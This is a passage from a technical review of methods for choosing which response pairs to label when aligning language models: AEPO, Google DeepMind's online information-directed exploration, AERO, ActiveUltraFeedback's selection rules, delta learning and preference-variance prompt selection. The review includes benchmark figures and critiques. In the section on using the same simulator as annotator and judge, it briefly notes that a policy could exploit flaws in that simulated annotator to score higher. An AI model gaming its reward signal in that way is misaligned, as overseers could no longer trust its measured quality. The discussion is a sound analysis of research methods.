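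A side test of different similarity measures raises another doubt. In it, AEPO with λ at 1 and the usual embeddings had an average Eurus score of 1,152, but the main experiment reports 1,105 for the same settings. That 47-point difference is about as large as AEPO's 46-point lead over random pairs, which scored 1,059 in the main experiment. Measuring similarity by plain word overlap in the side test gave 1,145, so AEPO doesn't seem to depend on a sophisticated measure of meaning.

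The trained models were also tested on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. At λ = 1, training on AEPO's pairs gave lower scores than training on random pairs on all four, with the largest gap on TruthfulQA (44.3 against 46.4). Each gap is small relative to the margin of error.

No person labelled or judged anything in this test. OASST and Eurus may share biases, for instance towards longer answers, in which case a method that suits one would also score well on the other. Jinnai and Honda also had GPT-4o judge the models and saw broadly the same pattern, which slightly reduces this concern. People would probably make the most mistakes on pairs of similar answers. AEPO avoids such pairs, so its lead over random pairs could grow with human labels. Jinnai and Honda leave that test to future work.

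AEPO saves labels but requires more computing. It involves generating 128 responses for each of 10,000 prompts, or 1.28 million in total. Choosing the pairs for all the datasets in the study took another 49 hours on a small graphics processor, while a DPO run took under an hour on a much larger one.

### The exception on helpfulness

Jinnai and Honda also trained on 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, split evenly between the helpfulness and harmlessness portions, and tested on 1,000 prompts from each. OASST again supplied the labels. On harmlessness, AEPO with λ at 1 reached a win rate of 71.6%, compared with 68.3% for random pairs and 64.2% for West-of-N with eight responses. On helpfulness, West-of-N with eight responses had the highest win rate, 63.0%, although it covered only a quarter of the prompts. AEPO reached 62.1% and random pairs 61.5%.

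They suggested that helpfulness is something to maximise, so a small set of excellent responses may be enough to teach it. Harmlessness means avoiding many different faults, which a policy might learn better from a varied set of middling responses. They also offered a simpler explanation, that AEPO may have found better and more varied responses in the harmlessness data.

West-of-N's one-point lead on helpfulness may be due to chance, since a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. In the published version, Jinnai and Honda also tested AEPO with λ = 0.5, and it reached 68.0% on helpfulness, five points ahead of West-of-N. This weakens the idea that a few excellent responses improve helpfulness more than broad coverage does.

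Jinnai and Honda recommend λ = 1, but on both kinds of prompt it did worse than the values on either side of it. As λ rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the win rate went from 68.0% to 62.1% to 63.8% on helpfulness, and from 80.1% to 71.6% to 77.7% on harmlessness. If λ only traded typicality against variety, one would expect a peak in the middle rather than a dip. If the three runs at each setting reused the same candidate responses, they also trained on the same pairs, and the small spread between them would understate how much the win rates depended on chance. A developer would need labels to find a good λ for a new dataset, which would reduce the number of labels saved.

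With λ at 0.5, AEPO even beat the version of West-of-N that used 64 times as many ratings, which reached 65.3% on helpfulness and 72.5% on harmlessness. Jinnai and Honda suspect over-optimisation, because the response that an imperfect reward model scores highest out of 128 may be degenerate. If so, OASST, which supplied the ratings, should have rated the heavily labelled policy higher. Instead it rated AEPO's higher, at 68.0% against 66.1% on helpfulness and 79.5% against 72.7% on harmlessness. These figures don't fit the over-optimisation explanation well, so the cause remains unclear.

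### Whether a typical response is a good one

The first version of the study called the typicality term "quality". The idea came from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many candidate texts and outputs the one most similar to the rest. This works well in machine translation, where good translations of a sentence resemble one another and bad ones tend to contain different errors.

The published version calls the same term "representativeness" and justifies it differently. Similar texts probably deserve similar scores, so a label on a typical response also provides information about the many responses like it. The new wording is safer because the typical answer is wrong when a model makes the same mistake in most of its 128 answers, and there may be no reason to reward the most typical answer to an open-ended request such as "tell me a joke".

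One example of the problem comes from JCommonsenseMorality, the study's Japanese dataset, in which people marked whether acts are morally wrong. They marked drinking your own coffee in a café as wrong. AEPO with λ at 0.5 paired the answer "Such an act is not morally wrong" with a longer answer that took much the same view, so a label on this pair can only train the policy to prefer one mistaken answer over another. West-of-N with eight responses included an answer that called the act unlawful, but Gemma 2, the Google model that rated the responses, ranked it worst of the eight even though it had been given the human verdict.

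This experiment came closest to using human labels, with 800 training examples and a larger Gemma 2 model as the judge. AEPO still had the highest win rate, so a rule that sometimes selects two wrong answers can outperform the alternatives on average.

Some direct evidence suggests that AEPO picks better responses than random selection does. On AlpacaFarm, its selected responses had higher average OASST scores than random ones, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. This result doesn't separate the effect of typicality from that of variety. The poor result at λ = 0, where variety has no weight, doesn't show that typicality is unhelpful, because the selected pairs were often near-duplicates. For a prompt that asked for a paraphrase of a sentence about cold weather, the two responses were identical. Labelling such a pair gives DPO no training signal, however good the responses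 are, because the two logarithms in its loss cancel whatever the policy does.

A more direct approach is to estimate quality with a model before people label anything. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues score responses with a language model judge, a reward model or a comparison with a reference answer, then select data by how good the responses are and how much their scores vary. Other methods choose pairs by the predicted quality gap alone. Both approaches depend on the scoring model's estimates of quality, so its biases can affect which responses people see.

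## Collecting labels while the model trains: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

AEPO chooses every pair before training starts, so its choices can't use anything that the policy or a reward model learns during training. In offline training, the policy's answers also drift away from the labelled ones as the policy changes, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Online training avoids this by collecting labels on the current policy's answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online training with a rule for choosing informative pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. They also projected a 1,000-fold reduction in labels at a larger scale, but nobody has measured this.

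### Four ways to collect the labels

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model. A reward model, rather than people, chose between the responses. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and fitted to human preference data. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the policy changes |
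|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | the starting model | a random pair | after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | the most recently retrained policy | a random pair | after every 400 batches |
| Online RLHF | the current policy | two random responses out of 16 | after every batch |
| Information-directed exploration | the current policy | the pair out of 16 responses whose predicted outcome varies most | after every batch |

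For the offline baseline, the team saved the policy at regular intervals and reported the version with the highest win rate on the test prompts. That choice favours the baseline, so it doesn't inflate the claimed reduction in labels.

Periodic RLHF repeatedly retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the labels collected so far. With batches of 64 prompts, the first retrained policy is available only after 25,600 labels. Until then the method is identical to offline RLHF, so it can't have any advantage at 20,000 labels. Shorter periods work better, but the extra retraining soon becomes impractical. The online algorithms avoid this retraining by updating both existing models slightly after each batch.

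### One cycle of the full method

A cycle of information-directed exploration begins with 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and the reward model selects one of these pairs for labelling.

A reward model's "head" is the part that outputs the score. Asghari and colleagues kept one main head for the scores used in training and added 100 more to estimate uncertainty. Each extra head combines two networks, a small one whose random weights stay fixed and another that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels for similar examples, the second network learns to compensate for the random one, and all 100 heads make similar predictions. Where labels are lacking, the random networks still make the predictions differ. This design, which the researchers call an epistemic neural network, adds well under 5% to the model's parameters.

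Each head predicts the probability that the first response in each pair will win. The algorithm selects the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the heads. The table shows this rule applied to three invented pairs, with the heads split into two equal groups.

| Score gap according to each half of the heads | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 |
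| −1 and +1 | 27% and 73% | 0.053 |
| +4 and +6 | 98.2% and 99.8% | 0.00006 |

The first two pairs both have an average prediction of 50%, but the rule passes over the first, where the heads agree, and favours the second, where they disagree. In the third pair the two halves also differ by two points, but they predict the same winner, so a label would add little.

One of the study's prompts asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. Out of 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." This example used the reward model's initial settings, before it was trained on any of the experiment's labels. At that stage the rule mostly detects that two texts are different, much like the variety term in AEPO. Its advantage over AEPO must come later, when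 the heads' predictions start to agree for some kinds of difference and the rule selects pairs that differ in other ways.

The simulated annotator then labels the 64 selected pairs, and the algorithm updates the main head and the 100 others. Next, it updates the policy using two pairs for each prompt, the labelled pair and the pair of highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, each in both orders. It then draws another 64 prompts, generates 16 responses to each and trains on the two best and two worst without further labels.

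One cycle therefore uses 64 labels but 2,048 responses. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 313 cycles and 640,000 responses. Like AEPO, the method saves labels by using more computation.

### The affirmative nudge

Without a further change, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it sharply worse. Fresh labels alone did not prevent this collapse. Going back to a policy saved before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of it, at the cost of a lower win rate. Asghari and colleagues got better results by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the training signal. They call it an affirmative nudge. For a response y compared with y′, the signal becomes

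P(y beats y′) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The usual penalty for moving too far from a reference policy also applies. Suppose the reward model gives the better response a 90% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the two responses receive signals of +0.4 and −0.4. With the nudge, and an invented value of 0.05 for ε, they receive +0.45 and −0.35. If the reward model predicts a tie, both signals are zero without the nudge, but with it both responses become slightly more probable.

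It isn't obvious why this should help. If the responses are ordinary samples from the current policy, adding the same constant to every signal leaves the average update unchanged. The policy's probabilities have to sum to one, so it can't make everything more probable at once:

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

Here ∇ means the change produced by a small change in the policy's parameters, and the sum runs over all possible responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) restates this result and shows that the constant matters when the responses come from a distribution other than the policy's. Many of the training pairs in the DeepMind experiment come from such a distribution, because the algorithm picks the highest and lowest scorers out of 16 responses.

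*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar constant in another algorithm, where it works like a little extra supervised fine-tuning on the sampled responses and keeps the policy close to the data. The nudge might prevent the collapse in a similar way. Making a bad response less probable doesn't determine which responses become more probable instead, and some of them may be text that the reward model has never scored. A slight pull towards freshly sampled responses would limit that drift. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on related algorithms rather than tests of this one.

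### Online training or better pairs

The main comparison changes both when the labels are collected and which pairs receive them. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, the plots show that periodic and plain online training both help but fall short of the full method. Asghari and colleagues don't report how many labels plain online training needs to match the offline result, so it's unclear exactly how much of the tenfold saving comes from each change.

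The curves don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because plain online training also differs from offline training in other ways. It adds the nudge and extra unlabelled prompts, and it learns from the best and worst of 16 responses to each prompt, whereas the offline policy learns from one random pair. Some of the online gain may therefore come from using the reward model more. The team's best attempt at online training without a reward model supports this, since it improved only somewhat on offline RLHF and fell well short of the online version with one.

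Information-directed exploration adds the rule for choosing pairs, but it also replaces the linear head that produces the main score with a larger one with two hidden layers. None of the four algorithms combines the larger head with random pairs, which would show how much the rule itself contributes.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to isolating the effect of how pairs are chosen. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) left the language model unchanged and trained only a reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model from 2023, generated 100 responses to each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A rule selected two, and a simulated annotator built on the larger Gemini Pro labelled the pair. To measure progress, the team used the reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses, then used the same simulated annotator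 to compare that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks one of ten heads at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then repeats this with other randomly drawn heads until it has two different responses, each with some chance of being the best available. The rule needed about a tenth of the labels to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Choosing pairs can evidently save many labels on its own, at least with a simulated annotator and best-of-100 sampling. It is less certain that a trained policy would gain as much, because in experiments by Hou and colleagues, better reward models helped best-of-n sampling considerably more than PPO.

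Uncertainty estimates were important to the result. The best rule without them, which favoured responses with high predicted scores, did clearly worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues followed one prompt for which the simulated annotator preferred a certain response 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the reward model trained with double Thompson sampling predicted this preference correctly, while the one trained with the rule without uncertainty did not. Earlier, both reward models had sometimes favoured the wrong response, but the heads' predictions were still consistent with that response being worse, so double Thompson sampling could recover.

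The rule that DeepMind adopted in 2026 had lost to double Thompson sampling in a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who called it infomax. It did very well at first but then fell far behind, and they suspected that it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor. In the newer experiment, the responses come from an improving policy, so poor ones become rarer, and there are only 16 to choose from. That may be why the rule now works better, although Asghari and colleagues' four-way comparison doesn't include double Thompson sampling.

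Christiano and colleagues got mixed results with a disagreement rule in 2017. Their rule used only three predictors, compared with 100 heads in the DeepMind experiment, so the quality of the uncertainty estimates may explain part of the difference in results.

### How ten becomes a thousand

To project the saving beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to the win rates of offline RLHF and of information-directed exploration:

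w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b take different values for the two methods. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and it approaches 100% as n grows. Collecting ten times as many labels multiplies the share of losses by 10^(−b), so losses fall faster when the exponent b is larger.

Call the offline values a₀ and b₀ and the exploration values a₁ and b₁. Exploration with n labels has the same win rate as offline training with m labels when (m/a₀)^b₀ = (n/a₁)^b₁. Solving for m and dividing by n gives the saving:

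m/n = C · n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), with C = a₀ · a₁^(−b₁/b₀)

If the two fitted exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If exploration has the larger exponent, the saving grows without limit, whatever the other values are, so the formula always predicts an enormous saving at some number of labels.

The published figures imply how much steeper it is. From 20,000 labels to a million, n grows 50-fold and the saving grows 100-fold, from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. So b₁/b₀ − 1 is log 100 / log 50, or about 1.18, which makes b₁ about 2.2 times b₀. If the exponents stayed the same, the saving would be about 15,000-fold at ten million labels and more than three million-fold at a billion.

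Small changes in the fitted exponents greatly change the projection for a million labels. The projections below assume that the saving at 20,000 labels is exactly tenfold.

| Ratio of the exponents, b₁/b₀ | Saving at a million labels | Offline labels needed for the same win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71-fold | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500-fold | 500 million |
| 2.2 | about 1,000-fold | about 1 billion |
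| 2.5 | 3,500-fold | 3.5 billion |

A billion labels is about 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline comparison. Both curves would also have to keep rising towards a 100% win rate. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than exploration, no number of labels would let it match exploration, and the calculated saving would be infinite. If exploration levelled off soon after 20,000 labels, the saving could stay close to tenfold. All the curves in the 2024 experiment flattened, which is some reason to expect levelling off here. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward model, in which they trained only small heads on top of a frozen network. They still speculated that savings could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels.

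A 1,000-fold saving in labels can correspond to a modest, though still valuable, improvement in quality. Suppose, using invented values, that b₀ is 0.1 and that exploration with 20,000 labels and offline training with 200,000 both reach a win rate of 70%. At a million labels each, the fitted curves would then give exploration a win rate of 87% and offline training one of 74%.

### The same simulator as annotator and judge

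The Gemini-based reward model that supplied the labels also judged the finished policies, so the win rate measures how well each method reproduced that model's preferences, including any mistaken ones. A policy that exploited a flaw in the simulated annotator would score higher, and an efficient method might produce such a policy sooner. The Weekly Salt raises the same concern about relying on a single simulator without fresh human labels, and doubts that the projected scaling would hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger base models.

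Some of the improvement is probably real. On one multiple-choice question about walking speeds, the offline policy made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the options was correct, while the exploration policy answered correctly. Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it was simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how often such improvements occur.

The saving could be larger or smaller with human annotators. Random mistakes alone needn't ruin the method. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated annotator chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and two labels on the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues found. Systematic differences between people are harder to handle, because the 100 heads estimate uncertainty about a single score for each response, while two groups of users may want different things. A slow annotator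 would also leave expensive hardware idle, because the algorithm needs 64 answers before it can update the models and write the next batch.

Asghari and colleagues leave out details that others would need to repeat the experiment, and no independent replication appears to have come out since March 2026. The closest later test uses a different algorithm. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) used disagreement between reward models to decide which prompts to send for labelling, which the DeepMind team had left for future work. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in a group votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are widely scattered, a separate reward model, standing in for human labellers, labels a pair of responses. If the votes mostly agree, the group supplies a pseudo-label, a preference label from a model trained on a limited number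 of labels.

Singhal and colleagues measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model not used in the training compares each answer with a reference answer. The win rates here are corrected for that model's tendency to favour long answers. SEA, an earlier online method, also uses disagreement to choose pairs but doesn't choose prompts in this way.

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
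| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% with 64,000 labels | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% with 64,000 labels | 11.5% with 45,300 | 11.7% with 27,300 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40.5% with 38,400 labels | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

AERO used less than half as many labels as online DPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, though its lead over SEA in quality is clear only for Qwen. The final label counts understate the difference from online DPO, because AERO had caught up much earlier. It reached 13.6% with Qwen after 6,800 labels and 40.6% with the larger Llama model after 6,600. That would be roughly one-ninth as many labels as online DPO for Qwen and one-sixth for Llama. However, these early figures come from single runs and the margins are narrow.

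Singhal and colleagues also ran a control that the DeepMind comparison lacks. On the smaller Llama model, they sent the same share of prompts for labelling but picked them at random, and left everything else unchanged. Across three runs, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels. This is good evidence that selecting prompts this way helps, although the judge was again the reward model that supplied the labels. That model always gave the same answer to the same comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with annotators whose answers vary.

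## Labelling pairs with a wide quality gap: the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

The DeepMind experiment and AERO both used their labels where reward models disagreed. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) that, with DPO, a rule of that kind can do worse than picking pairs at random. Their best results came from pairs in which one answer was probably very good and the other probably very bad. A model tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs improved more than one tuned on 60,000 random pairs. An AI judge supplied all the labels.

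### How the pairs are made

The main experiment uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Thirty open models answer each prompt. They range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so their answers vary a lot in quality. A reward model with 20 heads scores every answer and, as in the DeepMind experiment, disagreement between the heads measures the uncertainty. A selection rule then picks two answers to each prompt, and the judge decides which is better. After each batch of 64 prompts, the reward model is trained on the labels collected so far.

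Unlike DeepMind's method, this loop produces only a dataset. Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, on each finished dataset. As a separate test, they also trained a new reward model on each dataset.

The reward model that chooses the pairs uses a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as its frozen main network. That model had already been trained on many preference labels, which don't count towards the annotation budget.

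### The selection rules on one small example

Several of the rules come from research on "dueling bandits", a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The learner usually tries to find the best option while wasting few turns on poor ones.

Each answer i has a lower bound Lᵢ and an upper bound Uᵢ, which lie one or two standard deviations of the heads' predictions below and above its estimated score. With σ as the sigmoid function, the highest and lowest plausible chances that answer i beats answer j are

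p_max(i, j) = σ(Uᵢ − Lⱼ) and p_min(i, j) = σ(Lᵢ − Uⱼ)

Here are invented scores for five answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Lower bound | Estimated score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| D | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |

ActiveUltraFeedback introduces the rules DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) and DeltaUCB. In the next table, a "draw" means giving each answer a random score between its bounds.

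| Rule | What it looks for | How it chooses | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | every pair is equally likely | any of the ten |
| InfoMax | the most uncertain outcome | largest p_max − p_min | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | two likely winners | the highest score in each of two draws | A and B |
| DRTS | a likely winner and a likely loser | the highest score in one draw, the lowest in another | A and E, or B and E |
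| DeltaUCB | the widest plausible gap | largest p_max | A and E |

InfoMax picks C and D because C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 17% to 92%. Double Thompson sampling redraws until it has two different answers. It always picks A and B, since neither can score below 1.3 and no other answer can score above 1.2. Under DRTS, the loser is always E, and the winner is A about 68% of the time and B otherwise.

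Because the sigmoid rises with the gap, DeltaUCB only has to pair the response that has the highest upper bound (here 2.5) with the one that has the lowest lower bound (−3.5). It can still explore uncertain responses. For example, if C's range ran from −4 to 4, DeltaUCB would pair C with E, which would help test whether C was as good as its upper bound.

A and E are a very poor pair by the earlier Fisher information calculation, because the reward model already gives A at least a 98% chance of winning. But DPO uses the pair to change the probabilities of whole answers, and a clear winner and a clear loser can be useful for that even when the label is not in doubt.

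### Gains with DPO and with reward models

The DPO gains below are averages over four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), IFEval (following exact instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2. The reward-model gains are on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores better answers higher. All benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, so +0.046 is a gain of 4.6 percentage points. The quality gap is the average difference between the winner's and loser's scores on the judge's scale from 1 to 5.

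| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Quality gap | Gain with DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.3 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Double Thompson sampling was good at finding strong answers, but it paired them with each other. Its losing answers averaged 4.6 out of 5, so DPO was often learning to avoid good text. InfoMax kept choosing answers from small, older models because they are erratic and hard to score in advance, and even its winners averaged only 3.7. In the DeepMind experiment, all the candidates came from the current policy, so uncertain pairs didn't usually come from weak models, which may be why a similar rule worked there.

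The poor reward-model result for double Thompson sampling also seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues, who found it to be the best rule, but the tests differed. They tested whether a reward model could find the best of 100 answers from a single language model, and comparisons between two strong answers are good training data for that. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of mistakes.

Changing the pool of models gives more direct evidence that weak answers matter. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.073 with the 15 smallest and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. The method needs weak answers to contrast with the good ones, so a developer who collects answers only from the best available models would lose most of the benefit.

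Active selection saves many more labels with DPO than with reward models. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of only about a third. On three other collections of prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 0.088 to 0.114 with DPO, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random pairs. Judging all 30 answers and pairing the best with the worst did better than either rule there, but required 15 times as much annotation.

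### How solid the gains are

More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the average gain is +0.083 for DRTS, +0.067 for DeltaUCB and +0.036 for random pairs. Most of the remaining lead is on TruthfulQA.

The headline figures also come from a somewhat lucky run. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Those are still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward-model gains fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 from random pairs in the main experiment, so the two rules may be no better than random pairs for training reward models when they use every prompt.

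Tuning could explain part of the drop. The team tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and chose the best separately for DPO and for reward models. Random selection has no settings to tune. Anyone who had to repeat this search on a new dataset would also use up labels on it, which would reduce the saving.

The training loss matters more than one might expect. IPO, an alternative to DPO, moves the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps widening it. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. With the full dataset, random pairs nearly caught up under SimPO.

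| Selection | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS's lead of 0.015 under SimPO equals the standard deviation the team measured between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO beat DRTS pairs with DPO, though only because of a very large gain on AlpacaEval 2. The two new rules reach their best scores with far fewer pairs under all three losses, so there is stronger evidence that they reduce the number of labels needed than that they improve final quality. With InfoMax under IPO, the tuned model's score on GSM8K fell from 75.8% to 0.1%.

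The judge is another weak point. Qwen 3 235B judged the answers but was also one of the 30 models that wrote them, and seven of the others came from the same Qwen line. It agreed with human annotators on 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval. People and the judge probably disagree most about pairs that are close in quality, so wide-gap pairs might work well with human labels too, but the team didn't test that.

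### What the saving costs in computing

Writing 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours. The team also scored every answer with the judge, to compare many rules on the same answers, and this took another 600 GPU-hours. Someone using a single rule would need to score only two answers per prompt, which would take about 40 GPU-hours.

Random selection doesn't need the other 28 answers. At the same rates, 60,000 random pairs would take roughly 80 GPU-hours to write and label, while 10,000 DRTS pairs would take about 110, nearly all of it for writing answers that no judge sees. The smaller dataset trains a better model, but with an AI judge it isn't cheaper to make. With human labellers it would be cheaper, because 50,000 fewer labels would save $15,000 at the 30 cents per label that Dubois and colleagues paid.

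A smaller pool would lower the bill. With only the five largest and five smallest models, DRTS still gained +0.090 with DPO.

### Delta learning, which uses no labels

The winner of a wide-gap pair is so predictable that the label may not be worth paying for. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues found that replacing the judge's scores with those of a strong reward model made the tuned models significantly worse. But a cruder method that also skips the judge gave the best DPO result in their study.

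*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) claims that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it already writes. The first test used bold section headings. A small Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs taught the model to write more headings but set no limit on how many.

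Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for a simple classifier with two weak teachers. Training on either teacher alone may move the student away from the correct classifier, but the difference between the teachers points partly towards it. This is because the better teacher is closer to the correct classifier and, in high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's. The result holds only if training stops before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

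One experiment used model size as the label, treating every answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version's answer to the same prompt. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, which relied on much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs.

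Geng and colleagues found that larger gaps helped only up to about 0.55 points on a 1-to-5 scale, after which the gains levelled off. Random pairs in ActiveUltraFeedback already had a gap of about 1.0, yet DRTS still did far better with 2.8. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 0.55, which is the average difference between two fixed models, because the gap between a labelled winner and loser is positive even when the two models are equally good. Geng and colleagues also found that training a model to prefer answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model to those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter models left it worse than before. They suspect that DPO was suppressing answers much better than the model's own.

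The Allen Institute for AI has since made delta learning part of the full training recipe for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO on high-contrast pairs as the middle stage for its reasoning models, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improved the models more after this stage than directly after fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers found size-based pairs and pairs labelled by an AI judge to be complementary.

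### What goes wrong with only two models

Melikidze and colleagues tested delta learning by labelling Qwen 3 32B's response as preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's on every prompt. Training on these pairs with DPO produced a gain of +0.137, the highest in their main comparison. But a reward model trained on the same pairs gained +0.100, compared with +0.278 for random selection. The pairs also did worse than randomly selected ones with IPO (+0.098 against +0.123) and SimPO (+0.145 against +0.166).

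Curci and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the reward-model result especially well. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the winner 75% of the time. More prompts don't help, because every new pair has the same bias. A reward model can do well in training by recognising which model wrote an answer, but this doesn't help when other models write the answers. In a mixed pool, the same habits appear in both winning and losing answers, so the shortcut works less well.

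Their own experiments make delta learning look much weaker with DPO too. Tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original preference data, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. When they replaced those answers with ones from a single pair of models, tuning lowered the average by 0.14 points across the pairs they tried. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

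This is hard to reconcile with the +0.137. Curci and colleagues didn't use AlpacaEval 2, where the Qwen pairs made their largest gain. That can't fully explain the difference, since those pairs also improved the other three benchmarks by 0.077 on average. The two studies also tuned different models and used different judged datasets for comparison. For now, a developer can't know whether size-based pairs will work on a new model without trying them.

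### Choosing prompts by preference variance

The rules so far choose a pair for every prompt. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, chose the prompts themselves. The policy writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model estimates the chance p(i, j) that answer i beats answer j. Preference variance is the average, over all pairs, of

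( p(i, j) − ½ )²

The score is 0 when every pair is a tie and 0.25 when every pair has a certain winner. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because its answers are nearly all alike, while "How to hack a computer?" scores high because the model refuses in some answers and complies in others.

Two prompts can have the same widest gap in answer quality but different preference variances. If one of five answers is hopeless and the other four are equally good, four of the ten pairs have a clear winner and the variance is about 0.10. If two are equally good and three are equally hopeless, six pairs have a clear winner and the variance is about 0.15. In six comparisons with different datasets and reward models, choosing prompts by variance rather than by widest gap raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

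Guo and colleagues also proved that the size of a prompt's DPO update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts with almost no variance are therefore nearly useless. The bound is less informative about other prompts, because a thousandfold drop in variance lowers the limit only tenfold, and high variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee that it will help.

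The measured benefit was modest. Across two models and two datasets, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave length-corrected win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half. A reward model supplied the labels.

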